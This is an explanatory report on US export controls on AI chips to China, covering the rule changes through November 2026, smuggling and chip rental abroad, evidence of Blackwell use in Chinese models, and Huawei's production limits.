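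How easily China can catch up depends on what it is trying to match. It is close behind in the quality of its models but far behind in the number of agents it can run. The current situation therefore most resembles the case in which controls delay China without preventing it from following. Controls are more useful if the contest depends on the amount of AI labour, and less useful if one good model is enough.

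A government that is unsure about both assumptions cannot simply wait and see, because mistakes in either direction are hard to undo. It cannot recover chips that have already been sold, and Chinese companies that have moved to Huawei's chips may not switch back if it lifts the controls.

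## What do the US export rules restrict, and how have they changed?

The United States requires exporters to get a licence to sell AI chips above certain performance limits to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Since October 2022 it has repeatedly changed the limits, how readily it grants licences and which countries the rules cover, usually to tighten the controls but sometimes to loosen them.

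### How a control works

BIS publishes a list of controlled goods, defined by their technical properties. An exporter may need a licence for a listed chip because of where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. For example, a chip that a German company could buy without a licence may need one if the buyer is the German branch of a Chinese company. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations, such as Huawei, that face extra restrictions.

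BIS reviews each export license application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means that it will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" has no default answer. Changing this policy can allow or block exports even if the performance limits stay the same.

The rules also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if its production depended on certain American technology, software or machines. TSMC uses such machines, so the rule can cover a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country. Disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, even in a webinar or on a factory tour, according to SEMI (2026), a chip industry association.

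Separate controls cover what is needed to make AI chips. Exporters need licences to send advanced chipmaking machines to China, and Americans need permission to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Since December 2024, BIS has also restricted high-bandwidth memory sold as separate stacks. Memory already built into a finished AI chip falls under the rules for that chip.

### Measuring a chip's power

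The main measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers*

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800. It performs half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but each counts twice as much, so the TPP is the same.

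TPP only measures arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch data from its memory, which often limits how fast it can generate text. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange data quickly as well. Nvidia could therefore design chips for China that were slow at whatever the rules measured and fast at everything else:

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
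|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the data rate of its A100 and H100 chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions as the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as the originals.

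In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. BIS also created a lower tier of restricted data-centre chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, or 1,600 for those with a performance density of at least 3.2.

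Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both limits. It had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic power, which made it poor for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was much more useful for running finished models than for training new ones.

### From the first rules to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking machines. BIS wanted to keep China from acquiring technology that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

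A year later, BIS revised the rules to close what it called loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). It changed the measures of performance and extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because chips could reach China through them. It also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List. BIS also restricted more chipmaking machines, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese controls.

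In December 2024 BIS targeted China's ability to make its own advanced chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking machines, and extended American control over machines made abroad. BIS exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, from part of this extension. ASML's sales to China therefore depend mostly on Dutch licences, although the United States still presses for stricter licensing.

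The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was meant to manage the spread of computing power worldwide. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies, and capped sales to many other countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a buyer could still have received up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100 chips. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

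Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The older restrictions on China stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS warned companies at the same time that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. Because Huawei is Chinese, those rules could apply to its chips only through the foreign direct product rule.

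### Selling the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. It cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. The government did this by letter, without changing the published limits. In July it promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on rare earth magnets. In August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

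In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% charge. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The government collects the charge as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 is well over the limit at about 36,000.

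To get this treatment, an exporter must meet several conditions:

- **Volume.** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **American supply.** The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must check the chips there before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.
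- **Customer checks.** The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and the usual bans on military users still apply.

The volume cap could allow very large sales. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send China 500,000. These would have at least as much computing power as 500,000 H100s, or nearly 30% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. BIS justified the policy as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. Most of the conditions protect American supply, but they do much less to limit how much computing power China gets.

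The new policy covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. A Chinese company might therefore get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but BIS would normally refuse to license the same chips for the company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

It had become unclear whether exporters needed licences to sell to such subsidiaries, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a part of the regulations that BIS then stopped enforcing. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed these licences. It did not tell legitimate data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

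### The limit on renting chips abroad

None of these rules clearly prevented a Chinese company from renting chips that it could not buy. In November 2026 BIS tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before public comment. BIS released the text on 15 and 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register, its official journal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

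BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as preventing Chinese companies from using American chips to train and run models that could support military and intelligence work. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this limit into hardware:

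| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit for an AI developer, about 1.5% of the 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a training run across several buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. That might be enough to run models, but it would not help much with training a large one.

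The limit does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not left the country. It is also not a complete ban, since BIS will consider each licence application on its merits.

Sellers have to find out which companies rent chips from the data centres they supply. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about those companies, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit.

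Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. BIS threatens those that continue without one with future export restrictions.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. A Chinese video service can continue to rent chips to recommend videos to its users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The exception does not cover systems that generate new videos.

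Three other parts of the rule cover direct sales and the manufacture of chips:

- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for deals between preapproved parties.
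- **Chip designers.** BIS presumes that advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and it has now reduced the ways to do so. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad. It also affects designers from some friendly countries, such as Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.
- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally withdrew it, including the controls on model weights.

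### Whether BIS had the authority

Congress has given BIS power over the movement of goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip is a service. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. It has not become law.

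BIS argues that it is regulating what buyers do with American chips. This argument is fairly strong for new sales, because BIS has long restricted exports according to their intended use. It is weaker for chips already abroad, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer" within the foreign country, even if the chip stays in the same rack and only the customer changes. WilmerHale also points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

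The most contentious part is BIS's claim that its 2023 restriction on supplying chips "for" Chinese companies already covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this restriction to report themselves. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable. Even operators who expect to win in court may comply, because a data centre that loses access to new chips will soon have outdated hardware.

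The rule also divided the government, in WilmerHale's view. In its press release, BIS (2026) unusually said that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The public can comment until mid-January 2027, so BIS may still change the rule.

Congress is considering another bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on the chips to help detect diversion. SIA (2026), the American chip industry's main association, opposes the bill, arguing that such mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

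### What followed in November 2026

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States kept the restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official summary of the meeting.

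China did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, as Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reported. A researcher at its Commerce Ministry said China was being patient but could still act later. Relations then worsened for other reasons. By 1 December the United States had announced new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China planned to restrict exports of humanoid robots, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. The trade truce was due to last only until January.

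Nvidia stopped the sales that the January rule had allowed. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips, the series that includes the H200, to China. Its revenue forecast excluded such sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason.

The new rule left the policy on H200 sales to China in place, so it does not fully explain the halt. Chinese restrictions had already limited those sales, and Nvidia was under growing scrutiny in Washington. The company was also without Huang, the main advocate of selling to China. Its board had removed him the week before, and it reinstated him within days after Trump lobbied for his return.

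## How do Chinese firms still get American computing power?

Chinese firms buy the chips that American rules allow, buy smuggled ones, and rent chips in data centres abroad. By the end of 2025, smuggling had probably brought in about three times as much computing power as Nvidia's legal sales of the H20. But the smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with an upper end more than five times the lower end.

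### Legal purchases

Each version of the rules left some chips on sale, and Chinese companies stocked up on them. They bought A100s before October 2022, and A800s and H800s in the year after. DeepSeek probably still has a stockpile of A100s and Hopper chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States restricted it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the computing power of these roughly 1.5 million chips at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value for inference.

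Since mid-2025, the Chinese government has limited legal sales of American chips at least as much as the American government has. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports, and the same happened with the more powerful H200. The Indian Express reports that more than ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, were approved buyers, but that Chinese regulators withheld permission for large-scale imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. This conflicts with the interests of the companies, which want the best chips they can get now, but it helps the government secure customers for Chinese chipmakers.

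Some sales to China went through, with Nvidia selling $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At $25,000 a chip, the bottom of Allen's price range for leading models, that would be at most 96,000 H200s.

A much larger number may be held up in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s are in storage, according to a Reuters report cited by the Indian Express. At the same price they would be worth $15 billion, over six times the quarter's sales. If the number is right, Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as revenue, and China's own government is keeping out almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

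### How much do smugglers bring in?

Three research groups have estimated the total. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

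The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first of these estimates. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolates from cases reported in the press, using simulations that draw each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

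Epoch AI estimated the same quantity from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, but that the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each handles and got 700,000.

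The rough agreement between the two results is reassuring, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model for its count of dealers. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has ruled on either.

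The press has sometimes overstated Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, reports it as two million, almost twice the top of Epoch's published range.

### The American prosecutions

On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against three people connected to Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to divert servers to China in a scheme worth $2.5 billion. The indictment does not name Supermicro (FDD, *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026), and Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026).

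The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the defendants allegedly sold to one front company. Prosecutors say most of it went on to China, but they give a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers arrived. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the goods, by value, reached China.

Other cases are smaller. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second federal case from March 2026, worth about $170 million. The authorities later arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips. The best-established figure, 1,776 H100s, comes from a plea deal in the Hao Global case. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office.

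Other governments have acted too. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The destination was another Asian country, which the report does not name.

Smugglers can earn more than the US government spends on catching them. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

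### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for chips are the basis for suspecting that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. This gap alone is weak evidence, because some of the chips could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

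The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed in November 2026. In a statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, they promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not accuse Megaspeed of a crime.

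Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In 2025 Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that chips had been diverted, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, has since traced a complicated network of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China.

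The *New York Times* reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Megaspeed was added to the "no sell" list. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If that is right, the continued shipments reflect American policy more than smuggling.

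### Buyers with military ties

C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. They were not necessarily military units, and the records do not show that they used the chips for weapons.

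The number is far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of chips in the smuggling estimates, though the real total is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, over about six months. But a laboratory may need only dozens of chips to adapt an open-weight model for target recognition or cyber operations. These purchases are further evidence that the military aim of the controls is the hardest to achieve.

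### Renting abroad

Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, Malaysia became the main place where Chinese companies rented chips. Fortune (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips and take the results home.

The largest rental arrangement with a reported number of chips is ByteDance's. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites another *Wall Street Journal* report, on 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. If they are B200s, their combined TPP equals that of about 82,000 H100s, more than a third of what all of China's H20s supplied. They would also be about 100 times the new American limit on remote access.

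Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. The *New York Times* reported that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 would serve a large Chinese technology company.

Trade figures show how large the business in Malaysia is, but not who uses the chips. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.9 billion in all of 2024. Some of these chips serve Chinese tenants and some serve other customers. Others may have been smuggled to China. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the trade figures were consistent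 with smugglers sending over $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia to China between April 2024 and June 2025.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Nvidia had already told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A large operator could meet that condition and still rent thousands of chips to Chinese developers, so the government's limit is much stricter.

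### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published evidence that Chinese developers had used restricted Blackwell chips. He found it in the weights of six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with numbers that look random. PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models, generates them from a starting number called a seed and divides the work among the chip's processing units. The number of units determines where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first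 of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

Training then changes most of the numbers but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values, and checked each match against weights he had kept out of the search.

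He also ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 could not. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

A chance match is very unlikely. DePue calculated that the best accidental match in such a large search would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while his results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. A perfect score on 24 models is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the tests on real chips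 are stronger evidence.

AMD's MI300X can also produce the same layout if the user switches off about half of its units. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. Even if Chinese firms had used the MI300X, the argument would change little, because the United States also restricts exports of that chip to China.

The larger uncertainty is how the developers used the chips. They could have created the starting values on Blackwell chips and trained the models on other hardware, though it is hard to see why they would. You also can't tell from the weights where the chips were. The chips may have been smuggled into China or rented legally in Malaysia or Thailand. The developers had not commented in the coverage that The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reviewed.

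Outside checks are still incomplete. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he does not name, confirmed his results, but both companies compete with the Chinese developers. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code still lacked the data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro in mid-November, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

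DePue estimates that five training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000, but says he is not confident in these numbers. He estimates that Kimi K3 used about 4,500 of the chips.

### Adding the routes together

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. ChinaTalk's estimate that rented foreign compute makes up a fifth of China's supply then allows a rough total:

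| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | about 1.2 million, including 220,000 from H20s |
| Smuggled chips | about 660,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | about 470,000 |
| **Total** | **about 2.3 million** |

Smuggled and rented chips would thus supply almost half of the total. Adding the H20s brings the American share to nearly 60%, not counting the older A100s, A800s and H800s. With Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling, that share would still be a little under half. These figures combine estimates from different groups and leave out developments in 2026, including the H200 sales and ByteDance's growing use of Malaysian data centres.

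Leakage on this scale seriously weakens the controls. If the United States had closed both routes completely, China would have had about half as much computing power. Closing them partly could still reduce the number of agents China can run, but it would be much less likely to stop Chinese developers from training good models. DePue's 12,000 Blackwell chips equal about 27,000 H100s, or just over 1% of the total. Adding experiments, in the proportions that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed, would raise the models' share to only about 5% to 10%.

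The demand for smuggled and rented chips also shows that Chinese chips were not an adequate substitute. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Few companies would pay that, or send engineers abroad with hard drives, if they could buy enough good chips at home. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

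Liang complained about quantity, which doesn't show that Huawei's chips would be unsuitable if he had enough of them. But developers seem to prefer Nvidia for their hardest work. Epoch AI guessed from Chinese job advertisements that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. DePue's results fit this, since the newest models he examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and two other developers still carried traces of Hopper chips. One exception is Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised chips of its own.

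## Can China make its own advanced chips, and did the controls speed this up?

China already makes advanced AI chips, but far fewer than its developers want. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips will have just under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Part of Huawei's output also depends on processors and memory that it got from abroad and cannot easily replace.

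### Printing processors without the best machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. These cannot draw the smallest patterns in one pass, so the factory has to expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and can introduce errors. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until at least 2030.

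The factory also loses many of the processors it prints. Defects are scattered across each silicon wafer, so a large processor is more likely to contain one than a small processor. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors working. (The 70% is an assumption, not a measurement.)

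This probably explains why Huawei accepted less arithmetic power in its newer Ascend 950 than in the Ascend 910C, the best chip it made in 2025. The 910C combines two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect density in the example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. More of the smaller pieces also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many working ones from each wafer.

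However, other limits are tighter than the supply of processors. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make the number of Ascend chips the firm forecasts. It conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027.

### The shortage of memory

Huawei's most urgent problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before the American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, made very little HBM at the start of the year, so Huawei has had to build its chips around whatever memory it could find:

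| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Many of the processors in the 910C also came from abroad. TSMC made nearly three million of them in 2023 and 2024 for buyers acting on Huawei's behalf.

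Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its actual output will probably be higher, because the estimate leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's units this year.

Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic and about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the H200. That is probably too generous, because Huawei's chip benefits from 4-bit arithmetic, which those older Nvidia chips do not natively support.

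Huawei's 950DT compares better with Nvidia's B300 per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more for running a finished model.

### The chip deficit

The best-known argument that Huawei cannot catch up comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. After Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, multiplied the advertised power of each company's chips by the number he assumed it would make:

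| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips, middle case | Huawei's chips, high case | Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its production grows faster than Nvidia's, because its chips fall further behind in performance. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

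McGuire considered his high case very aggressive because it assumed Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many, while the US Commerce Department had expected only 200,000 from all of China. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases. Outsiders have therefore underestimated Huawei before, though foreign processors and memory explain much of the gap. The conclusion still holds, because even the high case leaves Huawei with a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

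Other estimates are lower, mostly because they count different things. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026 cites the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of total US output, including that of Nvidia's American competitors. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives less than 1%, but counts only the 750,000 newest chips.

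Advertised computing power also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform compared with Nvidia's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100 in use, although its advertised power is about 80% of the H100's.

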